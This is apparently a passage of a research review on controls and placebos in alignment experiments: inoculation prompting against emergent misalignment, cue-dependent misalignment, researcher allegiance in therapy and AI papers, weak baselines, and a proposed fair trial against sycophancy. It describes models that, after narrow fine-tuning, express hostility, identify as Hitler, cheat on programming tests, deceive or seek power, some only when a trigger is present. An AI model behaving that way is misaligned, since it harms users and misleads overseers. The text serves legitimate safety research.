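The clearest specific effect comes from research on emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. For example, a model fine-tuned only on insecure code may start to express hostility towards humans in conversations about other subjects. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code and added to every example a system prompt that called the model malicious and evil. They then tested the model without the prompt on eight open-ended questions. It gave far fewer misaligned answers than a model trained without the prompt, although it still wrote insecure code.

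The proposed explanation is that the prompt makes the bad code less surprising, so the model doesn't have to change its general character to fit the examples. A parallel study from Anthropic applied the same method to models that learn to cheat on programming tests, adding an instruction to cheat to each training prompt.

Tan and colleagues compared four prompts on the insecure code data:

- a general prompt, which called the model malicious and evil
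- a specific prompt, which described a model whose code often contains a subtle error but which is otherwise helpful and honest
- a placebo, which replaced the sentence about errors with a remark that users often ask for code
- a meaningless marker

The general and specific prompts both worked, while the placebo and the marker did not. The placebo had the same opening and closing sentences as the specific prompt, including the assurance that the model is helpful, honest and harmless outside of code, so that assurance does not explain why the specific prompt worked. The effect depends on describing the bad behaviour, whether broadly or narrowly.

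A prompt that works in one experiment can be much less effective in another. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs whose requests contained an odd marker and 6,000 secure programs whose requests did not. The model learned to misbehave only when the marker was present. The plain "malicious, evil" prompt had much less effect here, presumably because it did not describe what the model was learning. Prompts that mentioned an unusual token in the request worked, even if they did not specify which one.

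The tightest comparison kept the words of the prompt the same and changed only their meaning. The researchers first taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when the system prompt called it Bob. They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish, with the prompt "You are Bob." The model learned to use capitals but was much less likely to use Spanish, and the effect was about the same as if the prompt had explicitly asked for Spanish. Without the first stage of training, the same prompt had no such effect. A matching experiment, which used the name Alice for a model that writes in capitals, gave a weaker result, so the method is not fully reliable.

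Another team has since found that prompts describing the bad behaviour beat placebo prompts. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three models with 6.9 billion weights, two of which had alignment-focused pretraining. A strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3% in all three. An equivalence test showed that the prompt's effect differed by less than 3 percentage points between models with and without that pretraining. This margin is generous for an effect of 6 or 7 points, but the measured rates were much closer together than it required.

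### Neutral prompts that are not inert

A fixed prompt can change what a model learns even if the prompt's content is irrelevant. Suppose every example of insecure code begins with the same sentence about the weather. The model may learn to write insecure code only after that sentence, and the problem will seem to be gone when researchers test the model without it. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. They studied seven set-ups and could not determine how much of inoculation's effect it explains, because the amount seemed to depend strongly on the set-up. It probably explains little in Tan and colleagues' main experiment, since they also removed the placebo and the marker at test time and neither helped.

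One remedy is to vary the prompt's wording across examples, so that the model's behaviour cannot become tied to one exact sentence. Riché and Warncke found that this sometimes restored a wanted trait that the fixed prompt had suppressed, but often brought back the unwanted trait too.

A model can look safe only because the test lacks the cue that triggers its misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning that led some models to identify as Hitler and to give misaligned answers 11% of the time. With one inoculation prompt in the training data, the rate fell to 2% in tests with no system prompt but rose to 13% with certain other system prompts. A researcher who tested only without a system prompt would have reported that inoculation removed most of the problem.

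Inoculation also seems to work better on some faults than others. To stop being sycophantic, a model must supply the right answer as well as reject the user's false claim. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested inoculation with questions about greatest common divisors, and it rarely led the models to correct the user.

### Documents about a special mode

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare a model earlier, in midtraining, the stage between learning from raw text and becoming an assistant. They invented a token to name a special mode and wrote documents in which AIs behave badly in that mode but normally outside it. In a typical document, an AI in the mode plays down the signs of a heart attack, and a researcher then notes that the AI would normally tell the user to call for help.

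The researchers trained a model with 120 billion weights on 300 million tokens of these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. They then trained it to hold conversations and fine-tuned it on about 18,000 examples of risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with a system prompt that placed it in the special mode. They tested it without that prompt, using requests for similar advice (the near test) and tests of other misbehaviour, such as deception and power seeking (the far tests). With documents about a mixture of unsafe behaviours, the misalignment rate was 21% on the near test and 17% on the far tests, compared with 49% and 41% without the documents.

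To find out whether the subject of the documents mattered, O'Brien and colleagues wrote three harmless sets. In two of them, the AI in the special mode turns every conversation to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge. In the third, the mode makes no difference, and the AI behaves well both inside and outside it. These were the average reductions in misalignment, in percentage points:

| Documents | Near test | Far tests |
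|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour (four sets) | 31.5 | 20.25 |
| Harmless topics (three sets) | 9.33 | 13.33 |

The same system prompt without any documents did not reduce misalignment. If the harmless documents are a fair placebo, about 30% of the effect on the near test was non-specific, compared with about two thirds on the far tests. A researcher who ran only the near test would have thought the documents' subject mattered much more than it did on the far tests.

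However, the harmless documents may share part of what makes the unsafe documents work. The baking and bridge documents teach the model that odd behaviour in the special mode stays there, which is arguably the main lesson of the unsafe documents. The third set doesn't teach this, but it shows an AI acting well in tempting situations, which might reduce misalignment by itself. None of the conditions included a stricter placebo, which would be an equal quantity of new documents that never mention the mode or AI conduct.

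The harmless documents stopped working under reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for dangerous advice instead of giving it examples to copy. Misalignment then often spread beyond the special mode. The mixed unsafe documents prevented this in every run, while ordinary inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But when training also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting worked better than the documents.

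In the fine-tuning experiments, ordinary inoculation prompting led to less misalignment than any set of documents on the near test and about the same amount on the far tests. Adding a system prompt to the training examples also takes far less compute than training on 600 million tokens, so the documents were hard to justify as a replacement.

The result also depended on the model. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned the method on the 120-billion-weight model. It did not work consistently on a model with 30 billion weights. On one with 550 billion, the harmless documents did about as well as the unsafe ones, so testing only that model would have shown no sign of a specific effect. A repeat at the original size with newly drawn documents gave 26% on the near test instead of 21%, a large change compared with the 9-point effect of the harmless documents.

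The special mode's behavior also appeared without the invented token. When the system prompt described the model as being in "quarantine mode" but left out the token, the near rate rose from 21% to 51%, about as high as without any documents. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the same prompt had produced no risky advice.

### True and false answers with the same effect

In another experiment, two researchers tested whether training a model on false statements makes it dishonest in general. They gave Qwen 2.5 32B 400 blog posts and told it to make a case for each author's gender and commit to an answer. It was right 284 times. They used those 284 replies as one dataset and made its counterpart by changing one word in each, the final answer, to the opposite gender. They made a second pair of datasets from replies that the model itself had got right or wrong.

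They then tested the trained models on Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions about subjects that Chinese developers censor. In all four cases, the share of answers that repeated the government's account fell by about 14 percentage points, whether the training answers were true or false. Without the true datasets, the researchers might have concluded that training on falsehoods makes a model more honest. A second model, Gemma 3 27B, showed the same pattern.

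This fits Casademunt and colleagues' finding that ordinary instruction data also weakens censorship. Further training of almost any kind seems to reduce it, and guessing bloggers' gender has no obvious connection with Chinese politics.

If the model did not represent the author's gender internally, however, training it on the wrong one would teach it a mistake and nothing about lying. The researchers therefore selected persuasive false answers and checked whether the model's activations still contained the truth. For 34 such answers, a simple classifier recovered the author's true gender from the activations 74% of the time. Only the version trained on answers of this kind adopted the government's account more often, and the training had no effect on a test of lying under pressure. Training on false answers that contradict something the model represents internally may have a small specific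 effect, but the set of examples is too small to establish one.

### Error reports for small coding models

When a language model writes a faulty program, many developers show it the error before it tries again. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested whether the information about the error helps or whether any similar retry would work as well. The study used a coding model with 1.5 billion weights and 40 programming tasks that the model had found difficult. The model had four attempts at each task under each version of the intervention.

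İşcan supplied the error information in two ways. In the first, a controller added it to the prompt and learned from the results as it ran. In the second, İşcan trained a LoRA for the model on 1,964 failed programs and their errors. The table shows how many tasks the model solved at least once, judged by the tests that came with each task.

| Error information | In the prompt | In training |
|---|---|---|
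| Real | 10 | 8 |
| Removed | 12 | not tested |
| From other tasks | 8 | 10 |
| Baseline | 7 | 8 |

The baseline for prompts was the same controller without learning during the test, and the baseline for training was the model without a LoRA. İşcan decided in advance to credit the error information only if it beat both the baseline and the placebos by set margins. Prompts with real errors beat the baseline by three tasks, which met the margin, but lost by two tasks to a prompt with the same layout and no error information. Without the placebos, the result would have looked like modest support for showing models their errors.

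The study was too small to show that the content makes no difference. Its statistical test counts only tasks that one version solved and the other did not. The comparison of real errors with errors from other tasks had six such tasks, and four favoured the real errors. If each task were equally likely to favour either version, at least four of the six would favour the real errors (15 + 6 + 1) / 64 = 34% of the time. At least five would do so 11% of the time, so the result could have been significant at the usual 5% level only if all six had favoured the real errors.

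İşcan's pilot also used a placebo prompt that could not have worked. The prompt left out the task description along with the error information, so the model was trying to repair a program without knowing its purpose. Any sensible prompt would have beaten it. İşcan corrected the prompt before the main test.

### Why some neutral data leaves a model unchanged

The largest collection of matched datasets is in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment and on a harmless control for each dataset, which produced 104 control models. For 12 of the datasets, the control kept the users' questions and replaced the bad answers with good ones. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, using questions on subjects outside the training data, and scored each change as a share of the maximum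 possible worsening, much as Siu and colleagues scored improvements.

The average change was 0.233 for the bad datasets and −0.023 for the controls. Fine-tuning on the same questions without the bad answers was almost harmless, so the bad answers caused the misalignment.

The one exception among the controls was Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, which scored 0.275, while no other control scored above 0.090. The secure code dataset was also the only control that did not reuse the questions from its harmful counterpart, so Domingues and colleagues suspect that training on code in general caused part of the change. But the other seven models barely changed after the same training, so the mismatch in questions can't be the whole explanation. The harmful datasets also changed Ministral more than any other model. With only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, it is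 hard to know whether the exception would recur.

An average near zero can also hide real effects. The controls reduced deception by 0.114 while the bad datasets raised it by 0.429, so about a fifth of the gap between them came from the controls making models less deceptive. Good answers are a useful control for showing that bad answers do harm, but they do not have a neutral effect on honesty. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed after training on the bad datasets either, so its 13 inert controls are weak evidence that harmless data is inert.

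Similar data can have a large effect on a model that is already misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then tried to repair it. After 35 training steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% after 35 steps on correct health advice. Each repair used fewer than 200 examples.

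The health advice was unrelated to the original fault, so the repair didn't have to address insecure code. The experiment doesn't show whether any data would have worked, because it had no condition with neutral text or with answers that were neither good nor bad. Both datasets consisted of correct, helpful answers, which makes the health advice closer to general training in good conduct than to a placebo. Secure code also had a specific advantage, because the model trained on it wrote less insecure code afterwards than the one trained on health advice.

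When the same team trained an ordinary GPT-4o on correct advice, it did not become misaligned. One reason for the contrast is that an ordinary GPT-4o gives almost no misaligned answers, so correct advice has little to repair. Another possible reason comes from the team's account of emergent misalignment. They found a feature inside GPT-4o that is active in speech by morally dubious characters, and steering with it could cause or suppress misalignment. Training on bad answers seems to strengthen such a character, and a few correct answers may be enough to bring back the usual assistant.

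Censorship may be easy to disturb for a similar reason, if developers add it late in training and it stays only loosely connected to the model's other learning. Neutral data should then have less effect on a model with more censorship training, but nobody seems to have tested this. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that the strength of the opposing training also matters. The harmless documents helped against a fixed set of bad examples, but not against reinforcement learning that continually rewarded bad advice.

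Harmless data can also make a model worse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned after five to ten steps of training on ordinary replies written by people. Training on human replies may weaken the assistant character because their style differs from the assistant's own, even when their content is harmless. This might also explain why Casademunt and colleagues' Qwen model became less honest after training on replies written by a DeepSeek model. If style is the cause, training a model on its own replies should harm it least.

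## Studies of researcher allegiance in therapy and in AI research

Even a well-made placebo can't correct for a researcher who works harder on one treatment than on its rival. People who compare therapies often favour one, sometimes because they invented it, and psychotherapy researchers have tried for decades to find out how much this changes the results.

### Measuring a researcher's preference

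Most studies infer allegiance from the published article. Raters read the introduction and methods for signs that the authors expected one treatment to win. *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?* (Falkenström, Markowitz et al., 2013) rates each therapy in a trial from 0 to 3. A therapy scores 0 if the authors only say they will include it. Signs of strong allegiance include a reasoned prediction that the therapy will win and a long description of its procedures. A therapy that one of the authors developed automatically scores 3. The raters then subtract the trial's lowest score from every score, so a team with equal allegiance to both therapies has a relative allegiance of 0.

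Other scales count what the researchers did. Maddox and Berle (2024) used a seven-item scale in *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*. For example, a therapy gains a point if an author developed or advocates it, or if its therapists had more training than the other therapists. It loses a point if the researchers removed an important part of it or stopped its therapists from responding as any reasonable therapist would. Schünemann and colleagues used a scale that adds up the allegiances of the researchers, the therapists, their trainers and their supervisors.

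Both approaches have flaws. On the scale from 0 to 3, citing published evidence that one therapy beat another counts as a sign of strong allegiance, so a team that accurately reports a real advantage can look biased. The seven-item scale gives a point for extra hours of therapy, which might help patients whatever the researchers believe.

Luborsky and colleagues also asked researchers to rate their own allegiances, and asked colleagues who knew the researchers well to rate those allegiances too. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately. Researchers seldom disclose their allegiances in print. By one count that Maddox and Berle cite, 793 of 1,198 trials showed signs of allegiance, but researchers disclosed it in only 25.

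### How a preference can change a result

Allegiance can bias a trial without fraud. Falkenström and colleagues examined 39 trials in which the same therapists delivered both treatments. Researchers use this design so that one treatment doesn't benefit from having better therapists, but a therapist may still believe in one treatment and deliver the other half-heartedly. In one trial, the researchers acknowledged asking CBT therapists to use methods the therapists considered ineffective.

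Only one of the 39 trials measured which treatment its therapists preferred. This was the marital therapy trial in which far fewer couples divorced after insight-oriented therapy than after behavioural therapy. Six trials gave patients more of the treatment the researchers favoured, five used therapists with more experience in it, and five used therapists with more training in it. The true numbers may be higher, because about two thirds of the trials did not report their therapists' experience or training in each treatment.

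The favoured treatment's advantage grew by 0.10 standard deviations (interval 0.05 to 0.15) with each additional point of relative allegiance. At the maximum of three points, the increase would be 0.30, which is larger than the average gap of 0.20 between active therapies. In six trials, the researchers reported some attempt to balance the therapists' preferences, but none of these research teams favoured either treatment, so we can't tell from these trials whether balancing protects against bias when researchers do favour one.

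The choice of outcome can also favour one side. In the Oslo trial, a team that had measured only depression could have presented CBT as the more promising therapy, while a team that had measured only coping with work and social life could have made the same case for psychodynamic therapy.

Researchers may also leave disappointing results unpublished, as *Improving the methodological quality of randomized clinical trials assessing psychotherapy* points out. Some have a financial reason to, because they earn money from books or training courses on the therapy. Suppose two therapies are equally good, and researchers run many trials with 25 patients in each group, so that the difference in each trial has a standard error of about 0.28 standard deviations. If researchers published only the trials in which their own therapy came out ahead, the published average would favour it by about 0.23 standard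 deviations, even if every trial was perfectly run.

### How large the association is

Luborsky and colleagues found that three measures of researcher allegiance together explained 69% of the variance in how treatments compared across 29 studies. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) cite this figure as a reason to doubt whether findings in psychotherapy will replicate. The variance is between studies, so the figure does not mean that researchers' opinions account for 69% of a patient's recovery. Even three measures unrelated to the results would explain about 11% (3/28) of the variance in 29 studies by chance.

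*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) drew on a much larger body of evidence, combining 30 meta-analyses, and found an average correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and outcome. Squaring this gives about 7% of the variance, a tenth of the earlier figure. The correlation was similar for different treatments, patients and measures of allegiance. But it varied with the reviewers' own allegiance to the idea that allegiance causes bias, which may therefore have influenced their results.

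*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) examined 30 meta-analyses covering 240 trials of therapies against controls such as waiting lists and usual care. It compared the trials that had an allegiant author with those that did not. The odds ratio in favour of therapy was 1.31 times as large in the allegiant trials. For example, if 20% of control patients recover, and 33% of treated patients recover in trials without allegiance, then about 40% of treated patients would recover in trials with allegiance.

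By the usual conversion, the extra benefit is about 0.15 standard deviations. A bias of that size matters little when testing whether therapy helps at all, since Smith and Glass put the average benefit at 0.68. But it is most of the 0.20 difference between one active therapy and another.

The effect seemed to depend on how carefully researchers ran the trials. In this table, a ratio above 1 means therapy did better in trials with an allegiant author.

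| Trials | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|
| All | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) |
| Author developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists | 2.39 (1.15 to 4.99) |
| Bona fide therapy | 0.94 (0.68 to 1.29) |
| Therapy not bona fide | 2.51 (1.01 to 6.23) |
| Researchers checked how therapists delivered it | 0.99 (0.62 to 1.56) |
| Researchers did not check | 1.54 (1.01 to 2.35) |

Allegiance made no detectable difference when the therapy was bona fide or when researchers checked its delivery. However, the confidence intervals are wide and overlap, and dividing trials in many ways will produce a few such contrasts by chance. When Dragioti and colleagues analysed six features of the trials together, only the check on delivery significantly predicted the size of the allegiance effect, and it was barely significant (p = 0.042). They excluded comparisons between therapies, so a weakened rival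 therapy can't explain their result. Better delivery by the therapy's inventor might explain some of it. That would be a real benefit to patients in the trial, but patients of an ordinary therapist might not get it.

Schünemann and colleagues, however, concluded that their 50 comparisons of humanistic therapies with other approaches gave no clear evidence of an allegiance effect. Allegiance made a significant difference to two of five outcomes. One was symptoms at follow-up, on which humanistic therapy did worse by 0.37 standard deviations in trials whose researchers favoured the other approach, and by 0.16 in the remaining trials. For symptoms at the end of treatment, the figures were 0.32 and 0.13, a difference almost as large but not statistically significant.

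On all five outcomes, humanistic therapy did relatively better when the researchers were not against it. This evidence is limited because the same trials contributed to several outcomes and three of the outcomes had at most 12 trials each. Allegiance was also associated with whether the humanistic therapy was bona fide, so the effect of an unsympathetic researcher is hard to separate from that of a weak version of the therapy. Still, the results are compatible with an allegiance effect about as large as other reviews have found.

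Maddox and Berle also found no significant effect of allegiance in trials of cognitive processing therapy, which helps patients re-examine their beliefs about a trauma. In 17 trials with an active comparison, the therapy's advantage grew by 0.07 with each point of relative allegiance (interval −0.05 to 0.19). They concluded that allegiance had not unduly influenced this research. Allegiance can't have changed the average result much, because relative allegiance averaged only 0.88 points. Even if the slope is real, allegiance would explain about 0.06 of the therapy's total advantage of 0.25.

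### Whether researchers prefer what works

These correlations do not show that allegiance causes the results. As *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* explains, researchers may come to prefer a therapy because earlier trials found that it worked better. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* likewise distinguishes between allegiance as a possible confound and as a proven cause.

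If researchers' preferences reflect real differences between therapies, adjusting for allegiance will remove some of those differences along with any bias. In depression, adjusting for allegiance removed the small advantage that other therapies had over supportive therapy. That advantage may have been due to bias, or it may have been real and hidden by the adjustment.

In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) examined 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy, which they took to be equally effective. If researchers prefer treatments only because they work better, their preferences should not predict which of two equally effective treatments wins a comparison. But researchers' allegiance explained 12% of the variance in results.

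The argument assumes that the treatments are truly equal. The results varied little, which supports that assumption but also means that the 12% is a share of a small amount of variation. Wampold, one of the researchers who did the analysis, is a leading defender of equivalence. A critic could reply that small real differences remained and that the researchers running the trials had noticed them.

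*Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011) examined 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or PTSD and found that allegiance predicted the results more strongly in trials with weaker methods. We would expect this if good methods limit a researcher's opportunities to favour one side. If the link arose because researchers preferred the better therapy, we would expect careful trials to show its superiority at least as clearly as careless ones.

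The most direct evidence comes from pairs of trials in which two teams compared the same two therapies for the same disorder, but each team favoured a different therapy. *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?* (Zimmerman and Marcus, 2024) identified 19 such pairs. A pair counted as consistent with bias if both teams found their favoured therapy better, or if one did and the other reported a tie. Ten of the 19 pairs met this criterion. *Allegiance Association or Bias?* (Zimmerman, 2021), an earlier account of these pairs, reported the pattern in five of the seven most closely matched pairs. A real difference between the therapies better explained a minority of pairs.

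This pattern can also arise without bias. If the first therapy really is better and each trial has a 50% chance of detecting the difference, then in a quarter of pairs the team that favours the first therapy will find it better and the other team will find a tie. A quarter is the highest rate expected by chance when both trials are equally sensitive, so we would expect at most about five such pairs out of 19. Ten or more would occur about 1% of the time. Bias therefore probably explains some of the pairs. However, Zimmerman and Marcus relied mainly on the teams' stated conclusions, and allegiance may have affected how a team described its results more than the results themselves.

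Allegiance does not always bias a trial. Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues (2011), in *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects*, describe a trial in which investigators with different allegiances jointly tested three treatments for binge eating at more than one site. The relative results of the treatments were much the same at each site.

### What corresponds to allegiance in AI

AI researchers also test methods they have invented, but their enthusiasm can't affect a model the way a therapist's enthusiasm affects a patient. A model computes the same thing from the same prompt and steering vector no matter who runs the experiment. Allegiance can affect the result only through the researchers' choices, such as which rival methods to include and which results to publish. Many of these choices are recorded in the code, so they should be easier to measure than a therapist's enthusiasm.

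Someone coding an AI paper for allegiance could first ask who devised each method, and then who tuned each one and how hard, which is the closest equivalent to asking who trained the therapists. Who wrote the prompt baseline matters for the same reason, since a single hurried sentence is no fairer a test of prompting than a discussion group run by an untrained student is of psychotherapy. Researchers may also choose a test that suits their method, as when Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the topics that their autoencoder represented well.

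Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods score higher. Suppose each method has many possible settings, such as the layer and strength of a steering vector or the wording of a prompt, and the scores for these settings average 60 with a standard deviation of 5. A researcher who tries 20 settings of one method and keeps the best can expect a score of about 69. If the researcher tries only one setting of the other method, its expected score is 60.

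Testing the chosen setting on new questions does not remove this 9-point gap. New questions correct for luck in choosing the setting, but the chosen setting really is better than an average one. The comparison is still misleading because the rival also had a setting that would have scored about 69, and nobody looked for it.

This can easily happen in otherwise careful work, such as Jørgensen and Hansen's. They tuned their method for choosing features on seven forums and one layer of the model, then also tested it on four other forums and a second layer. But they treated prompting as having nothing to tune, so they tried one machine-written prompt per topic, compared with 20 steering strengths per feature. A language model could easily have written 20 prompts per topic, and they could have chosen among them with the same questions they used to choose the steering strength.

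### Weak baselines in machine learning

Researchers in other parts of machine learning have repeatedly found that some of a new method's apparent advantage came from poor tuning of the methods it was compared with. A recent example concerns optimisers, the procedures that update a model's weights at each step of training. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for language models, and researchers have claimed that newer ones train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned ten optimisers thoroughly and compared them on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. The best newer optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

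The newer optimisers were still better, so the earlier researchers had exaggerated a real advantage. Wen and colleagues blame unequal tuning and misleading tests, such as comparing models partway through training, when the ranking can still change. They also found that the best settings for one optimiser may be poor for another, so comparing methods under identical settings is also unfair. The same is probably true of comparing steering methods at a single strength.

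The problem may be common in some fields. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve equations that describe fluids, in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*. Of 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak baseline.

A poor control can exaggerate a result even when researchers tune both sides equally. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied models that make predictions from tables of data. For example, a model might predict whether a borrower will repay a loan from columns with names such as "savings". Researchers often test whether the names help by shuffling them among the columns. If the predictions get worse, they conclude that the real names were useful. But shuffled names may actively mislead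 the model, so Sheem and colleagues separate two effects:

real − shuffled = (real − neutral) + (neutral − shuffled)

Each term is a model's score with one kind of column name. Neutral names are meaningless labels that still distinguish the columns. The first bracket measures how much the real names help, and the second measures how much the shuffled names hurt. On a credit dataset, real names beat shuffled ones by 0.066 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they scored 0.003 below neutral names, so the whole gap came from the harm done by shuffling. On a banking dataset, real names scored 0.032 below shuffled ones but 0.089 above neutral ones, so the shuffling test would have hidden the benefit of real names.

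Sheem and colleagues then audited 25 published comparisons from nine studies. They accepted a claim that some knowledge improves predictions only if the comparison included a control that removed that knowledge, preserved everything else the model received, and left the model and its training unchanged. Eighteen comparisons came with an explicit claim of this kind, but only one of those had a control that clearly met all three requirements. Eleven controls failed at least one, and the published descriptions of the other six were too vague to judge.

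When a study fails a requirement, its comparison can't show that the knowledge helped, though the knowledge may still have been useful. Nine studies are too few to show how common the problem is in machine learning, and none was about alignment. Sheem and colleagues did not record whether researchers with a stake in a method used worse controls, so their audit is evidence about weak controls, not allegiance. But researchers could make the same mistake wherever they use scrambled data as a placebo. İşcan's study of coding models avoided it for prompts by including both error reports from other tasks and a prompt with no error information.

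### Coding alignment papers for allegiance

The table applies the questions about allegiance to five papers that compare a method of the authors' own with some form of prompting.

| Paper | Authors' own method | Tuning of own method | Rival prompt | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, *AxBench* | ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | Strength chosen on separate requests | Written by a language model, not tuned | Prompt |
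| Jørgensen and Hansen | Autoencoder features with new labels | 20 strengths tried for each feature | Written by a language model, not tuned | Prompt |
| Xenos and colleagues | Vectors with accidental content removed | Tuned for each concept | One short instruction | Prompt on AxBench, own method on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | Vectors that imitate a prompt | Several versions; strength matched to the prompt's coherence | Also supplied the vectors' training data | Own method on AxBench and character traits, even on formatting |
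| O'Brien and colleagues, *Inoculation Midtraining* | Documents about a special mode | Tuned on the main model | Ordinary inoculation prompt | Prompt or a tie after fine-tuning, mixed after reinforcement learning |

These papers are not a random sample, so the table illustrates the coding but can't be used to estimate how often allegiance affects alignment research. A proper study would select papers at random and have two people code them without seeing the results. Dragioti and colleagues' two raters were also blind to the results, and they agreed on 216 of 240 trials.

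The coding is still useful for interpreting a single paper. *AxBench* tuned its own method, which still lost to untuned prompts. Unequal tuning can't explain that result, since tuning the prompts could only have increased their lead. Xenos and colleagues also tuned their vectors more than the prompt, but their vectors won on three of the tests, so the extra tuning might explain some or all of their advantage there.

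Researchers can report a result against their own method and still not be neutral. In *AxBench*, the researchers' own method, ReFT-r1, lost to prompting but did much better than sparse autoencoders, a rival form of steering. They had also built the benchmark, and a benchmark attracts more attention if it shows that a popular method performs badly. O'Brien and colleagues had no such obvious reason to report that a simpler method often matched or beat their own.

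*AxBench* and the rebuttal by Jørgensen and Hansen roughly resemble one of Zimmerman and Marcus's pairs. Wu and colleagues, who had developed a competitor to sparse autoencoders, found that autoencoders did far worse than LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen, who had developed a better way to use autoencoders, found that autoencoders did about as well as LoRA. By the rule used for therapy trials, this pattern is consistent with allegiance bias. But Jørgensen and Hansen also changed the features and the topics, so the two papers did not test quite the same thing. Both teams found that prompting did best, and this finding is more credible than either team's finding about autoencoders because neither team had a stake in prompting.

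In AI research too, researchers may prefer a method because it works. They try many ideas, drop most of those that fail and write papers about the rest, so we would expect their own method to win in most papers even if every comparison were fair. A high win rate would therefore not establish bias. A better test would be whether a method's advantage shrinks when other people tune the rival method, as happened with the optimisers, or whether it is larger in papers that tuned the two methods less equally. No one seems to have tested either systematically for alignment interventions.

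## How to design a fair test of an alignment intervention

Weak controls and unequal tuning can determine the result of a comparison before anyone runs the final test. The example trial in this section is designed to prevent both. It tests how best to make one model less sycophantic. The model must be open, because steering requires access to its activations.

### The eight arms

An arm is one condition of a trial. This trial has eight, and each starts from an identical copy of the model:

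- no intervention
- a tuned prompt, which tells the model to put accuracy before agreement
- a neutral prompt of the same length and layout, about something like date formats
- a steering vector against sycophancy
- placebo vectors, both random and shuffled, with the same off-target KL as the real one
- targeted fine-tuning, on conversations where the assistant keeps to a correct answer under pressure but gives way when the user is right
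- general fine-tuning, on honest and considerate replies to users who don't push back
- neutral fine-tuning, on conversations that have nothing to do with honesty or pressure

The three fine-tuning arms use the same number of examples and training steps. The same model writes all the replies, because a change of style can affect behaviour by itself. Each sense of "specific" and "generic" is tested with its own comparisons.

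| Question | Arms to compare |
|---|---|
| Is it better to target one failure or good conduct broadly? | Targeted and general fine-tuning |
| Does the effect come from the named ingredient? | Tuned and neutral prompts; real and placebo vectors; targeted and neutral fine-tuning |
| Does a specialised method beat an ordinary baseline? | Steering vector and tuned prompt; targeted fine-tuning and tuned prompt |

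A fair test needs an arm with no intervention to measure total effects and to show how much the neutral arms do by themselves, which may be a lot. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Training on correct advice alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, and by 31 points in Qwen3.5-9B when it answered without reasoning first. Kaplan therefore measured the effect of harmful advice against the models trained on correct advice.

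The trial also needs enough placebo vectors. With 20 placebos, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%, which requires the real vector to beat all of them. Luo and colleagues first made 100 placebos of each of three kinds. After correcting for three comparisons, their smallest possible p-value was 3/101, about 0.03, so no result could have met their threshold of 0.01. They needed at least 299 of each kind, which is why the final audit used 320. Some shuffled vectors will still contain part of the real direction, so the researchers should report how similar the shuffled vectors are to the real one.

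### What to measure

Every test question has two versions, one where the user is wrong and one where the user is right. An intervention succeeds only if the model corrects mistaken users more often without contradicting correct ones. Luo and colleagues made this precise by deciding in advance that the score with correct users could fall by no more than 0.10.

The near test uses new questions similar to the tuning questions. The far tests might include feedback on a bad poem, or long conversations like the manager's, where the pressure comes later. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about one subject, either politics or research on language processing, and tested them on the other. Vectors that clearly worked on their own subject typically kept a little under half of their effect on the other.

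The trial also needs tests of warmth and general ability, including some that the people tuning the interventions don't know about. When Raj's limit on lost ability was set at 3 percentage points, accuracy on a mathematics test that the limit didn't cover still fell by about 10 points on average, though the fall was statistically significant in only 14 of 56 cases.

If the model can reason before it answers, researchers should test it with reasoning on and off. Kaplan compared a Qwen model trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful with one trained on correct advice. With reasoning on, the first model chose self-interested answers about 1 percentage point more often, a difference too small to detect. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. A sycophancy trial that used only one setting could reach a conclusion that doesn't hold in the other.

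### Who tunes each method

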